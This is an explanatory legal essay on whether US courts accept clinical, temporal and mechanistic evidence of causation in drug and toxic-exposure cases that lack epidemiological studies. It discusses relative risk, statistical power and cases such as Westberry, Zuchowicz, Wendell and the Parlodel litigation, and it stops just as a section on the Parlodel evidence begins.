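# Proving Causation by Clinical and Mechanistic Evidence When Population Studies Are Missing

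## What has to be proved, and why population studies are sometimes missing

A person who falls ill after taking a drug or working with a chemical and sues the manufacturer must prove that the product caused the illness. Courts in the United States usually look for that proof in epidemiology, the study of disease patterns in populations, and especially in studies that compare exposed and unexposed people. For some harms, no such studies exist. The claimant may then rely on a doctor who has ruled out the other likely causes, on symptoms that faded when the exposure stopped and returned when it resumed, or on a biological explanation of how the substance causes harm. Courts disagree about when such evidence is enough. A similar question arises for artificial intelligence, where data on the rate of harm per use are mostly missing but researchers can examine a model's internal computations.

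### General and specific causation

Courts distinguish general causation, whether an exposure can cause a given harm in anyone, from specific causation, whether it caused a particular person's harm. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology* that the plaintiff in a toxic tort case (a lawsuit over injury from a substance) must prove both, and that the evidence on general causation comes from studies of groups.

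In the 1950s, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers. That result helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but it could not establish that cigarettes caused any one smoker's tumour, since some nonsmokers get lung cancer too. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) write in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* that epidemiologists investigate whether an agent can cause a disease. They place specific causation, or whether the agent caused a particular person's disease, outside epidemiology, and note that courts have had to work out for themselves how to decide it.

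Not every case needs this kind of proof. A driver whose leg breaks in a collision does not need epidemiological evidence, because the mechanism is obvious and the injury is immediate. For a few "signature diseases", the diagnosis is almost enough to prove specific causation. Asbestosis, for example, does not occur without asbestos. The hard cases involve diseases that have several causes or no known cause, and that appear some time after the exposure. All fifty states require some evidence of general causation in complex product and medical cases, which neither side disputed in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co.; Phippen v. Walgreen Co.* (2026), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. That requirement does not specify what kind of evidence is needed.

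### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

In a civil case, a claim must be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Lawyers often express this as a probability above 50%. Medical witnesses are often asked for an opinion to a "reasonable medical certainty". Although the phrase sounds far stricter, most courts take it to mean the same standard, according to Wong, Gostin and Cabrera (2025) in *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony*, and practising physicians have no equivalent of it.

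Evidence must be both admissible and sufficient to support a verdict. The judge first decides whether it is admissible, meaning that the jury may hear it. The judge may also have to decide whether the admitted evidence is sufficient, meaning that a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff based on it. Admissible testimony can still be insufficient. In *Brock v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1989), a jury found that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused a birth defect. The Fifth Circuit overturned the verdict, noting that no published study had found a statistically significant increase in birth defects among the children of women who took the drug.

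Excluding expert testimony often ends a case before it reaches a jury. *Rutledge* concerned claims that acetaminophen (paracetamol) taken during pregnancy causes autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The trial judge excluded all five of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation and then gave judgment for the defendants in about 550 cases. In July 2026 the Second Circuit held that the judge had wrongly excluded three of the five, and sent the litigation back. It took no position on whether the drug causes either condition. The court explained that an expert's opinion must be reliable to be admitted, which is a lower standard than being correct.

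The test of reliability is in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as the Supreme Court has read it in three decisions:

- *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), another Bendectin case, ended the practice of asking only whether scientists generally accept a method. It made the trial judge a gatekeeper, who considers whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among scientists.
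- *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) allowed a judge to exclude an opinion when there is too wide an "analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for abuse of discretion.
- *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the gatekeeping duty to every kind of expert, and asked of each the same intellectual rigour in court as in ordinary professional work.

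The amendment to Rule 702 that took effect on December 1, 2023 answered two complaints, as the National Academies explain in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025). The first was that many federal courts treated whether an expert had enough data and had applied the method soundly as questions of weight for the jury. The side offering the expert must now demonstrate "to the court" that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. The second complaint was that experts would start from a sound method and claim more than it could support. The amended rule requires that the opinion itself reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts.

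The amendment did not require any particular kind of study. An expert who has not read every paper on the subject can still testify, and once the judge finds the requirements met, the jury weighs any further criticisms. But a plaintiff without population studies can no longer rely on a judge to leave gaps in the expert's evidence for the jury to consider. The judge now applies the "more likely than not" standard to whether the expert's reasoning is reliable, and the jury applies it to whether the product caused the harm.

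### Relative risk and the figure of 2

The usual measure of an exposure's effect is the relative risk, which is the rate of a harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. In an example from Green and colleagues, a researcher follows 100 exposed and 200 unexposed people for a year and finds 40 cases of a disease among the exposed and 20 among the unexposed. The rates are 0.4 and 0.1, so the relative risk is 4. A relative risk of 1 means no association.

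A simple step leads from this number to the civil standard of proof. Had the exposed group fallen ill at the unexposed rate, it would have had 10 cases. It had 40, so 30 of the 40, or 75%, are excess cases. In general the excess share is

(RR − 1) / RR

where RR is the relative risk. At a relative risk of exactly 2 the share is 50%. Above 2, more than half of the exposed people with the disease would not have had it without the exposure, and so, the argument runs, any one of them probably owes the disease to it. Some courts accept a relative risk above 2 as enough to send specific causation to a jury, and some insist on it. Others refuse to treat it as a threshold; a federal court in New Jersey called it "not so much a password to a finding of causation" as one item among several.

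The step depends on assumptions that can fail. The association has to be causal rather than a result of chance, bias in the study, or confounding, in which another factor that accompanies the exposure causes the harm. The plaintiff has to resemble the people in the study. The agent must not interact with another cause. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but together they multiply it by 50 or 60, so neither separate figure fits a smoker who worked with asbestos. And if the exposure brings forward a disease that would have occurred anyway, the relative risk understates the chance that it did so in a given person.

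A relative risk is also an average. Green and colleagues quote a calculation in which a relative risk of 1.5 is the average of a relative risk of 5 in a tenth of the population and 1.1 in everyone else. By the formula, the exposure accounts for 80% of the disease in the susceptible tenth and about 9% in the rest. A court that applied the average would reject the claims of both groups, though members of the first have a strong case. This is one reason a few courts have let plaintiffs succeed on a relative risk below 2 when they also had individual evidence, such as proof that a competing genetic cause was absent.

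### Why rare harms go unstudied

The best way to test whether a substance causes a disease would be to give it to a randomly chosen half of a large group of people and then compare how many in each half develop the disease. This is unethical when researchers suspect the substance is harmful, unless it is a drug whose possible benefits seem to outweigh its risks. Trials of such drugs sometimes reveal a side effect. For all other substances suspected of harm, epidemiologists must observe people who were exposed for other reasons.

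With a rare harm, they must observe a great many of them. Take one that strikes 1 in 100,000 unexposed people a year, and suppose that exposure doubles the rate. A researcher wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the doubling is real. The usual significance level is 5%: if the exposure had no effect, chance alone would produce so large a difference no more than 5% of the time. For two groups of equal size, with yearly rates r₀ and r₁, the standard approximation is

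person-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₁ − r₀)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% level and to 80% power, and a person-year is one person followed for one year. Putting in 0.00001 and 0.00002 gives about 2.4 million person-years in each group. After all that, the researcher would expect only about 47 cases among the exposed and 24 among the unexposed. An exposure that quadrupled the risk would be easier to catch, but by the same formula it would still take some 440,000 person-years in each group.

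A case-control study avoids the need to follow millions of healthy people. Researchers start with people who already have the disease, find comparable people who do not, and compare how many in each group were exposed. This works well if the exposure is common. When 30% of the healthy comparison group has been exposed, about 140 cases and as many controls are enough to detect a doubling of risk with the same power. When only 1% has been exposed, the study needs about 2,400 cases. For a disease that affects 1 in 100,000 people a year, that is every new case in a population of 240 million over a year. Neither design is practical when both the disease and the exposure are rare.

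Clinical trials are much too small to fill the gap. Under a rule of thumb called the rule of three, if none of *n* people suffers a harm, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/*n*. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance of no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A year-long trial in which 3,000 people take a drug and none develops the disease therefore excludes only risks above 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level. The doubled risk in the example above is 2 in 100,000, one-fiftieth of that.

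Funding can also be an obstacle, since a harm with a few dozen victims may never attract the money for a study that would need millions of participants. The Ninth Circuit remarked in *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2017) that there are "rare diseases that do not impel published studies", a passage that the National Academies quote.

The 5% significance level is unrelated to the 50% threshold of the civil standard, though Green and colleagues note that lawyers and judges commonly confuse the two. A significance test gives the chance of seeing such data if the exposure had no effect, not the probability that the exposure is harmless. A court that insists on significance is therefore accepting more missed harms, especially where cases are few, in exchange for fewer false accusations. It is not requiring 95% certainty.

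### No study, a small study and a negative study

The statement "No study shows that this product causes the disease" can be true in three different situations. Much of the argument over substitutes for epidemiology depends on which one a court is facing.

In the plainest, nobody has done a study. The absence of a result is then no evidence in either direction.

Sometimes researchers have studied the question, but in too few people. Suppose that a study of the rare harm above covered 100,000 person-years in each group. Researchers would expect two cases among the exposed and one among the unexposed, and an exact statistical test would detect the doubling less than 1% of the time. They would almost certainly report "no significant association", whether or not the product was dangerous. The confidence interval, the range of relative risks reasonably compatible with the data, shows this weakness.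 Green and colleagues give the example of a study with a relative risk of 1.5 and a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.4, which is compatible with both no effect and more than a tripling of the risk. Researchers can sometimes overcome the problem by pooling small studies in a meta-analysis, although the method is controversial for observational studies, which tend to differ in design.

In the remaining situation, large, well-conducted studies have found no increased risk. If they had high power to detect a doubling of risk, and the upper end of the confidence interval lies close to 1, they are real evidence against general causation. In *Norris v. Baxter Healthcare* (2005), the Tenth Circuit held that a plaintiff facing an extensive body of such studies must confront it and bring reliable evidence to the contrary. Even good negative studies cannot prove a product absolutely safe, and an average relative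 risk close to 1 could still hide a risk confined to a small group of susceptible people. But a doctor's opinion that might be reasonable when there are no studies is much harder to defend when it contradicts good data.

### What plaintiffs offer instead

**Differential etiology** is a process of elimination. An expert lists the plausible causes of the patient's illness, which courts call ruling in, and then uses the patient's history, tests and exposures to eliminate causes, which courts call ruling out. The expert concludes that the most likely remaining cause is responsible. When emphysema is blamed on workplace chemicals, for example, the expert would want to know whether the patient smoked. Courts often call the method differential diagnosis, but Wong and colleagues point out that doctors use that term for working out which disease a patient has, and that "differential etiology" is a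 term invented in law that physicians do not use. It is disputed whether the elimination can itself show that a substance belongs on the list.

**Dechallenge and rechallenge** compare the same patient with and without the exposure. Dechallenge means stopping the exposure to see whether the harm fades, and rechallenge means restarting it to see whether the harm returns. A doctor may do this deliberately with a drug, or it may happen when a worker goes on leave and comes back. The Fourth Circuit relied partly on such a pattern in *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi AB* (1999), where it upheld an expert's testimony although no epidemiological study existed.

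**Mechanistic evidence** is evidence of the steps by which a cause produces its effect, such as how a chemical reaches an organ, what it does to the cells there, and how that damage becomes the disease. Much of it comes from toxicology, which uses animals and human cells and tissues because it is unethical to test suspected poisons on people. Researchers can closely control the dose in the laboratory, but not in observational studies of people. According to the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), knowledge of a mechanism helps epidemiologists judge whether an association is causal, and population data help toxicologists judge whether an effect seen in mice or in a dish carries over to people. Toxicologists lack that help when there are no population studies.

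## The case for letting clinical and mechanistic evidence suffice

Some judges and legal scholars hold that a plaintiff can prove causation without a population study. Neither the civil standard of proof nor Rule 702 requires a particular kind of evidence. They argue that testimony from a careful doctor who knows the patient, the exposure and the competing explanations can meet both standards, especially if there is a known mechanism by which the substance could cause the injury.

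### Westberry and the talc-coated gaskets

James Westberry worked at a plant in Greenwood, South Carolina, that made skylights and windows. Gislaved Gummi AB (GGAB) supplied the rubber gaskets and coated them with talcum powder because bare rubber was hard to handle. In January 1994 Westberry became a gasket cutter, taking the gaskets out of their boxes and putting them into a cutting machine. He received no warning about talc and wore no protective gear. He soon had constant sinus trouble. That July he spent four days in hospital with a severe infection, and from September he had several operations, including one in which surgeons obliterated his frontal sinuses. He sued GGAB for failing to warn him, claiming the talc had aggravated a sinus condition he already had. A jury found in his favour.

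Westberry's main witness on causation was his own doctor, W. David Isenhower Jr. On appeal, GGAB argued that the doctor's opinion had no scientific basis. Isenhower had no epidemiology, peer-reviewed articles, animal studies or laboratory data. Nobody had found talc in tissue from Westberry's sinuses, and no study indicated how much talc would cause sinus disease. Judge Wilkins, writing for the Fourth Circuit in *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi AB* (1999), agreed that Isenhower had no scientific literature to rely on but upheld the verdict.

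Isenhower could still put talc on the list of possible causes, because GGAB's own safety data sheet, the document that describes a product's hazards, warned that "inhalation of dust in high concentrations irritates mucous membranes". Nobody disputed that the sinuses are mucous membranes. Isenhower had also run a test of sorts. While treating Westberry he tried keeping him off work, and saw the sinuses improve at home and worsen when he went back. Wilkins accepted that two events can coincide without one causing the other, but held that timing can be compelling evidence in the right circumstances. (It can also mislead, since many symptoms come and go by themselves.)

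GGAB's objection about dose was more serious. Several courts had said that a plaintiff must show both the level of exposure that harms people and the level he received, and nobody had measured the talc in the plant's air. Westberry could only describe it. The black gaskets came out of the box looking white or grey. Talc lay so thick around his work area that people left footprints in it, and at the end of each day he had to clean up with a blower, which put the talc back into the air. GGAB's expert conceded under cross-examination that if there had been that much talc, he would change his opinion that it was not the cause. The court held that precise figures are helpful but often unavailable, and that an expert does not need them when there is evidence of substantial exposure.

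GGAB also objected that Isenhower had not excluded a cold that Westberry caught in May 1994 or the waterskiing he did that summer. Isenhower had explained on the stand why he blamed neither, which was enough under *Westberry* because an expert does not have to eliminate every other possible cause. A rival explanation from the defendant affects how much weight the jury gives the opinion, unless the expert has no answer to it.

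The facts of the case support something narrower than a general licence to replace studies with ruling out other causes. GGAB hardly contested that talc could irritate sinuses. Its lawyer told the jury in his opening argument that a lot of airborne talc could cause "some kind of problem with mucous membranes", and that the question was how much had got into the air. A man who had stood in the dust all day was a good witness on that. The doctor relied on judgement to get from irritation to a disease bad enough to need surgery. Nor was the harm clearly rare. Sinus disease is common, and nothing in the opinion suggests that a study of workers exposed to talc would have been impractical. The harm was unstudied, and the lack of data is harder to excuse than it would be if the harm were too rare to study.

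### Liver failure, a drug overdose and a rare lymphoma

Four years earlier, the Fourth Circuit had upheld a verdict reached without epidemiological evidence, in a case with better physical evidence. Antonio Benedi regularly drank three or four glasses of wine on weeknights. In February 1993 he took normal doses of Extra-Strength Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen, for flu-like aches. Five days after he started, he arrived at a hospital in a coma, with his liver and kidneys failing, and surgeons gave him an emergency liver transplant.

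In *Benedi v. McNeil-P.P.C., Incorporated* (1995), the evidence that replaced population studies came largely from Benedi's body. Judge Anderson listed the appearance of Benedi's liver under the microscope, the Tylenol still in his blood, his liver-enzyme levels, his history of drinking followed by several days of Tylenol, and the lack of evidence for a virus or any other cause. The hospital's pathologist had judged the liver damage characteristic of acetaminophen poisoning, and two liver specialists explained to the jury how alcohol and acetaminophen together become toxic.

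A medical review, *Drug-Induced Hepatotoxicity*, describes how drinking can make acetaminophen more toxic. A liver enzyme called CYP2E1 converts some acetaminophen into a poisonous by-product. Alcohol competes for the same enzyme, so the liver makes less of the by-product while a person is drinking. But alcohol also slows the enzyme's breakdown, extending its half-life from about 7 hours to about 37. The enzyme accumulates, and once the alcohol is gone, more of it is available to convert acetaminophen into the by-product. That sequence fits Benedi, who had acetaminophen but no alcohol in his blood on admission.

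The manufacturer, McNeil, blamed the herpes virus. Benedi had tested negative for it on admission and positive two days later, but in between he had received eight units of blood from eight donors. The transplant surgeon added that herpes would have quickly destroyed the new liver too. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether slides of the old liver showed herpes. The jury believed Benedi's experts and awarded him $7.85 million in compensation. On appeal, Anderson wrote that epidemiological studies are "not necessarily required to prove causation" if the expert's method is sound, and declined to call doctors' everyday methods unreliable. He also cited an earlier asbestos case in which the court had let an expert use studies of high exposures to estimate the danger of low ones.

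Benedi's case required a fairly short step beyond the known science. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expert panel had already concluded that acetaminophen could damage the livers of chronic alcoholics, although it considered normal doses safe. The open question was whether normal doses could do the same to someone who drank as Benedi did. McNeil had received sixty reports of liver injury in people who combined alcohol with therapeutic doses, but the trial judge let the jury use such reports only as proof that the company had notice of a danger, not that the danger was real. In 2016, the federal trial court in Philadelphia, the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, let another expert testify that recommended doses can cause acute liver failure.

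Judge Calabresi's opinion in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) went further, because nobody had previously linked the drug to the disease. Agents of the US government had negligently prescribed Mrs. Zuchowicz 1,600 milligrams of the hormonal drug Danocrine, double the authorised maximum. She took that dose for a month and a lower one for two more months. About four months after she stopped, doctors diagnosed primary pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the artery to the lungs that strains the heart and is not explained by another heart or lung disease. A national registry had recorded only 197 cases from the mid-1980s to 1992. Mrs. Zuchowicz died while the case was pending. So few people had ever taken such an overdose that her husband could not offer even anecdotal evidence of others developing the disease after one.

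He relied instead on two professors. Richard Matthay, a lung specialist at Yale who had treated her, ruled out all the causes of secondary pulmonary hypertension and every drug then known to cause the primary form. He testified that she had been healthy before the overdose, that her symptoms began shortly after it, and that her illness followed the same course as accepted cases caused by other drugs. Randall Tackett, a pharmacologist, proposed a mechanism. In his opinion, the overdose lowered her oestrogen and raised her insulin and her free testosterone and progesterone, and these changes disturbed the lining of her blood vessels, which normally balances substances that widen the vessels against substances that narrow them. Tackett had studies indicating that such hormones could upset this balance.

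The trial judge, sitting without a jury, found for the husband. The Second Circuit affirmed and held that Matthay's testimony alone could support a finding that Danocrine caused the disease. But the government was at fault only for the excess dose, so the court also had to decide whether the overdose, and not merely the drug, caused the disease. Calabresi drew on a principle from older accident cases. If an act is wrongful because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a court may infer that the act caused it. Regulators limit doses because higher ones carry more risk of side effects, so an injury from a drug taken at too high a dose fits the principle. But the inference applies only after the plaintiff has shown that the drug caused the injury, so it cannot help to prove that Danocrine causes pulmonary hypertension.

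On that point the evidence was thin by scientific standards. Matthay could rule out only known causes, and Tackett's chain of hormonal steps was plausible but untested at this dose. The appeals court also applied a lenient standard, asking only whether the trial judge had clearly erred, so another judge might have rejected the same two witnesses and also been affirmed.

Judge Gould's opinion in *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2017) concerned an even rarer disease. Maxx Wendell developed ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, at 12. From 1999 to 2007 he took mercaptopurine (6-MP), which suppresses the immune system. For part of that time he also took infliximab and then Humira, which block an inflammatory protein called TNF. In July 2007 doctors diagnosed him with hepatosplenic T-cell lymphoma, and he died that December at 21. Doctors had reported only 100 to 200 cases since the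 disease was first recognised, and more than 70% of them were idiopathic, meaning they had no known cause.

Maxx's parents' experts were Andrei Shustov, an oncologist who had treated seven patients with the disease, two of them on the same combination of drugs, and Dennis Weisenburger, a pathologist with over 30 years' experience of such cancers. They relied on Maxx's records, the fact that 6-MP is a known carcinogen, and published case studies, some of which gave rates of the lymphoma in different groups of patients. Weisenburger also applied the Bradford Hill criteria, a standard set of considerations for judging whether an association is causal. Both doctors admitted that they could not have published their opinions in a medical journal, and Shustov explained that data is publishable but opinions are not.

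The trial judge excluded both experts, partly because of the idiopathic cases. The Ninth Circuit called the issue a "close question" and reversed. Gould held that expert testimony does not require animal or epidemiological studies, that the standards for testifying differ from those for publishing a paper, and that an expert need not rule out an unknown cause as long as the proposed one was a substantial factor. Geiger and Baldwin (2017), in *Ninth Circuit Improperly Lowers Admissibility Bar for Expert Causation Testimony*, objected that the ruling contradicted the Supreme Court's decisions on expert evidence and created a split among the federal appeals courts. But the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal by Teva, the drug's manufacturer (*Teva Can't Get Justices To Nix Suit Alleging Drug Cancer Link*, Law360, 2018).

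The clinical reasoning in the case depended heavily on rough population data. Shustov put the chance that Maxx would have developed the lymphoma without 6-MP at one in six million, but that figure alone does not prove causation. If the drugs had raised the risk to only 1.2 in six million, then by the formula (RR − 1) / RR they would account for only a sixth of the cases among people who took them. The probability that the drugs caused his lymphoma depends on how much more common the disease is among the exposed, and for that the doctors had only the published comparisons. The trial judge had found those comparisons inadequate because the experts had not shown that all the differences were statistically significant or that the bowel disease itself was not responsible. Weisenburger did cite at least one paper that found no added lymphoma risk from bowel disease.

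The 70% figure is not conclusive for the other side either. Out of 100 cases, 70 would be in people who never took the drugs and 30 in people who did. If 1% of the population took the drugs, we would expect fewer than one case among them at the background rate, so nearly all of the 30 would be excess. If 30% took them, we would expect 30 cases, so there would be no excess. The share of unexplained cases is therefore uninformative without an estimate of how many people took the drugs.

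Weisenburger himself gave a looser account, testifying that when a patient has known risk factors, "you tend to assume that those risk factors were the cause". Green and colleagues regard elimination as valid only when a substantial proportion of the competing causes are known. The Schachtman Law blog post *Differential Etiology and Other Courtroom Magic* quotes that passage and calls the inability to rule out unknown causes the "fatal flaw" of much expert testimony.

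### When the clinical evidence fails

Judges who accept clinical evidence do not accept all of it. In *Heller v. Shaw Industries, Inc.* (1999), Chief Judge Becker gave one of the fullest defences of relying on such evidence, but the plaintiff still lost. Carol Heller blamed her asthma and wheezing on chemicals from a new carpet. The trial judge had faulted her doctor for citing no studies and for not ruling out every other cause. Becker held that both demands were too strict because soundly ruling out other causes and showing a strong link in time between exposure and illness would generally be enough.

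But the timing was weak evidence that the carpet had caused the illness. Heller's symptoms began about two weeks after the carpet went in, although her doctor expected a reaction within 24 hours. Her husband, whose illness the doctor also blamed on the carpet, had been ill before it arrived. When the couple returned to the house six days after the carpet's removal, she began wheezing again, and air tests that day detected virtually none of the suspect chemicals. The Third Circuit called the timing "questionable at best and exculpatory at worst" and upheld the exclusion of the doctor's opinion.

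The plaintiff's expert relied more on mechanistic evidence in the Ninth Circuit case *Kennedy v. Collagen Corp.* (1998). Charlotte Kennedy developed an atypical form of lupus, an autoimmune disease, after her third injection of Zyderm, a wrinkle treatment made from cattle tissue. No study showed that Zyderm causes lupus, but her expert had evidence of an intermediate step. Peer-reviewed research and the company's own clinical trials had found that bovine collagen can make patients produce autoantibodies, which attack the body's own tissue and are a hallmark of lupus. Kennedy had produced them too, and had elevated levels of another antibody common in lupus caused by drugs. The court held that a jury should hear the expert. The argument's weakness is that a treatment can produce a marker of a disease without producing the disease, and the company's trials had found autoantibodies in numerous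 patients.

### The arguments and the replies to them

Supporters argue from medical practice. Physicians "do not wait for conclusive, or even published and peer-reviewed, studies" before making a diagnosis, as Becker put it. They make life-and-death decisions based on experience, examinations and the patient's history. Since the Supreme Court asks experts for the same rigour in court as in their ordinary work, it seems odd to ask more of doctors who testify.

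But a doctor's decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on the probability of being right. If a safe substitute is available, it makes sense to stop a drug that has a 10% chance of being the culprit, whereas a court needs a probability above 50%. Doctors also tend to find out when they have diagnosed the wrong disease, because the treatment fails, but they may never find out that they were wrong about its cause. An oncologist, for example, can treat a lymphoma without knowing what caused it. In *Westberry* the court quoted an earlier ruling that differential diagnosis "does not frequently lead to incorrect results". Even if doctors rarely misidentify diseases, that does not show that they are equally good at identifying causes. This objection applies less to Isenhower, who had to know whether the workplace was making his patient ill in order to treat him, and who checked.

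The argument from rarity is that requiring studies is unfair to people whose injuries are too rare ever to be studied, because they will lose however good their other evidence is. Gould quoted an earlier decision for the view that the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" should have their day in court even though the medical literature, which "will eventually show the connection", has not yet done so.

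That last phrase assumes what the plaintiff has to prove. Literature on a harmless product will never show a connection, and the first several people to sue over it look just like the first several victims of a dangerous one. The lack of a study also doesn't strengthen the remaining evidence. A doctor who has seen seven patients with a disease has less to compare a new case with than one who has seen seven hundred, and this difficulty influenced the courts that rejected claims that the lactation drug Parlodel caused strokes. The argument supports only the more modest conclusion that when a study is impossible, its absence should not count as evidence for the defendant.

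Margaret Berger, a scholar of evidence law, argued that if plaintiffs cannot win without studies, a manufacturer that never investigates its product is safer from lawsuits than one that does, because research may produce the evidence the next plaintiff needs. The cases above give this some support. Collagen's trials helped Kennedy's expert, GGAB's data sheet listed talc as a cause, and the reports in McNeil's files showed that it had notice. A company that had recorded nothing would have been harder to sue. If clinical evidence could suffice, a company that believed its product was safe would have a reason to pay for a study, since a large study that finds no link is the best answer to a doctor's opinion.

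Critics can reply that drug companies are not free to choose whether to test their products, because regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale. The threat of liability also cannot produce the missing knowledge about the rarest harms, because no company can enrol enough people to study them. The company would pay for lawsuits over harmless products as well as harmful ones. And even if a rule would lead to more research, that is no reason to believe a particular doctor. Berger's point is strongest for industrial chemicals and consumer goods with many users, where a study is feasible and nobody has done one. The case of talc on gaskets fits that description better than the case of Maxx Wendell's lymphoma.

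Finally, supporters trust the trial itself to test the evidence. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof as the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible" evidence. In *Benedi*, for example, the jury heard both accounts of the liver slides and heard about the transfusions that could explain the positive herpes test, so it had concrete facts for choosing between the accounts.

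But the Court also warned in *Daubert* that expert evidence can be "both powerful and quite misleading". Jurors can follow a dispute about blood transfusions more easily than one about whether rates of a rare lymphoma in different groups of patients are comparable. In the second kind of dispute, they may rely on the experts' credentials instead. The Ninth Circuit did this to some extent when it stressed that the Wendells' experts stood "at or near the top of their field". An eminent witness is more likely to know the literature, but eminence is no substitute for data that the literature lacks. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 weakens the argument further, because a judge who doubts an expert's reasoning can no longer simply leave those doubts to the jury.

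### Rutledge and aerotoxic syndrome

Calabresi returned to the subject 28 years after *Zuchowicz*, in the Second Circuit's July 2026 opinion in *Rutledge*, on acetaminophen in pregnancy. The opinion helps supporters of clinical and mechanistic evidence less than it may appear to, because population studies existed and the dispute was over what they meant. The FDA had followed the question since 2014. In each review it noted that some studies found an association with neurological problems in children, but that their limitations and inconsistent results prevented it from determining the cause. In 2021, thirteen scientists published a statement, signed by 78 others, that urged caution about the drug in pregnancy without concluding that it causes autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Other scientists replied that the evidence was too weak to justify even that advice.

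The Second Circuit held that when scientists disagree in this way, a qualified expert who applies an accepted method may present one acceptable interpretation of the evidence. A plaintiff without studies can cite *Rutledge* to argue that an opinion is not unreliable merely because other scientists reject it. The decision does not establish that timing, elimination or a mechanism can replace data. The court also upheld the exclusion of two experts for gaps in their reasoning. One had not properly weighed the Bradford Hill criteria. The other had not explained how he derived a threshold of dose and duration from the studies, and he had far more data than Isenhower did.

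*Aerotoxic Syndrome and the Future of Toxic Tort Law* (Natalia Brown, *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, 2026) makes a fuller argument for combining different kinds of evidence. Aerotoxic syndrome is a disputed illness that some flight crew attribute to contaminated cabin air. Most airliners draw cabin air from the engines, without filters designed to remove certain chemical contaminants. When a seal wears or a part fails, engine oil or hydraulic fluid can leak into the air, and heat can turn it into a mixture that includes compounds toxic to nerves. Crew have reported dizziness, headaches and breathing trouble right after these "fume events", and lasting neurological and cognitive problems after repeated exposure. No US or major international regulator recognises the syndrome as a disease.

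Brown objects in particular to the order in which courts take the evidence. In *Williams v. BP* (2025), for example, the Fifth Circuit required the plaintiff to prove general causation before it would consider specific causation. Brown argues that logic does not require this order. If investigators have documented when and how heavily a person was exposed, responsibly ruled out other explanations and found that the symptoms match a known biological pathway, that one case can itself be evidence that the substance can cause the harm. *Zuchowicz* is an example of this inference. Brown would keep the current burden of proof and the reliability requirement, but would have judges assess toxicology, mechanism, exposure records and clinical findings together, along with any epidemiology. Brown acknowledges the risk of holding companies liable on contested science, but weighs it against the risk of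 dismissing valid claims and leaving a hazard in place.

Aerotoxic syndrome is a hard test for this proposal. Westberry involved one irritant, a visible dust, and one affected organ, whereas an aerotoxic plaintiff is exposed to a mixture that varies from flight to flight and has symptoms that many other conditions can produce. Separate lines of evidence strengthen one another only if each could have come out differently. A list of symptoms broad enough to fit almost any patient would seem to match a mixture with many possible effects, whether or not the air caused the symptoms. A British government committee that reviewed several hundred reported fume events in 2007 found a link "plausible" in a number of incidents because of their timing, but judged the evidence insufficient to establish causation. Causation is hard to establish partly because nobody knows what most crews have breathed.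 According to Brown, aircraft carry no systems to detect the contaminants, and federal rules set no exposure limits for the chemicals at issue.

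## The case for requiring population studies or equally strong proof

Other judges have examined the same kinds of evidence and found it too weak for a jury to hear. This disagreement is best documented in the litigation over Parlodel, a drug that stopped new mothers from producing milk. Courts across the United States heard several of the same experts rely on much the same material but reached opposite results. The three appeals courts that ruled against the women all said that population studies were not required, but they found no other evidence that could reliably support the same conclusion.

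### Parlodel and the injuries after childbirth

Parlodel's active ingredient, bromocriptine, is a modified form of a compound from ergot, a fungus that grows on cereal grains. The drug blocks the hormone that triggers milk production. The FDA approved it for that use in 1980, and about 9 million American women took it, according to Judge Henry's opinion for the Tenth Circuit in *Hollander v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2002). By 1984, when some 500,000 women had used it, the agency had received reports of seven women with seizures, three with strokes and seven with high blood pressure alone. The manufacturer, Sandoz (later Novartis), replied that all these conditions also occur in new mothers who take no drug.

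Sandoz commissioned a population study, completed in 1988, which did not find that the drug caused strokes or seizures. The FDA considered the study too small to settle the risk of stroke. The agency asked manufacturers to stop offering the drug for this purpose, but Sandoz at first refused. The company complied after the FDA began formal proceedings in 1994.

Most of the women whose cases reached the appeals courts had suffered a haemorrhagic stroke, in which a blood vessel in the brain bursts. Tina Glastetter, 36, was overweight and a heavy smoker, and had her stroke near the end of a two-week course of the drug. Dee Hollander's blood pressure jumped to 180/90 about two hours after her first dose. It returned to normal the next day, although she kept taking the drug. She had a stroke about six days after giving birth. Melissa Globetti, 33, had a heart attack five or six days after giving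 birth to her sixth child. She did not smoke, had no family history of heart disease, and had unusually low cholesterol.

Kenneth Kulig, a toxicologist from Colorado, was an expert for all three. In the stroke cases, he and his colleagues argued that bromocriptine narrows blood vessels (vasoconstriction), that the narrowing raises blood pressure, and that the higher pressure can burst a vessel in the brain. No one had tested the whole sequence, so they gathered support for the separate steps.

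### The evidence, strand by strand

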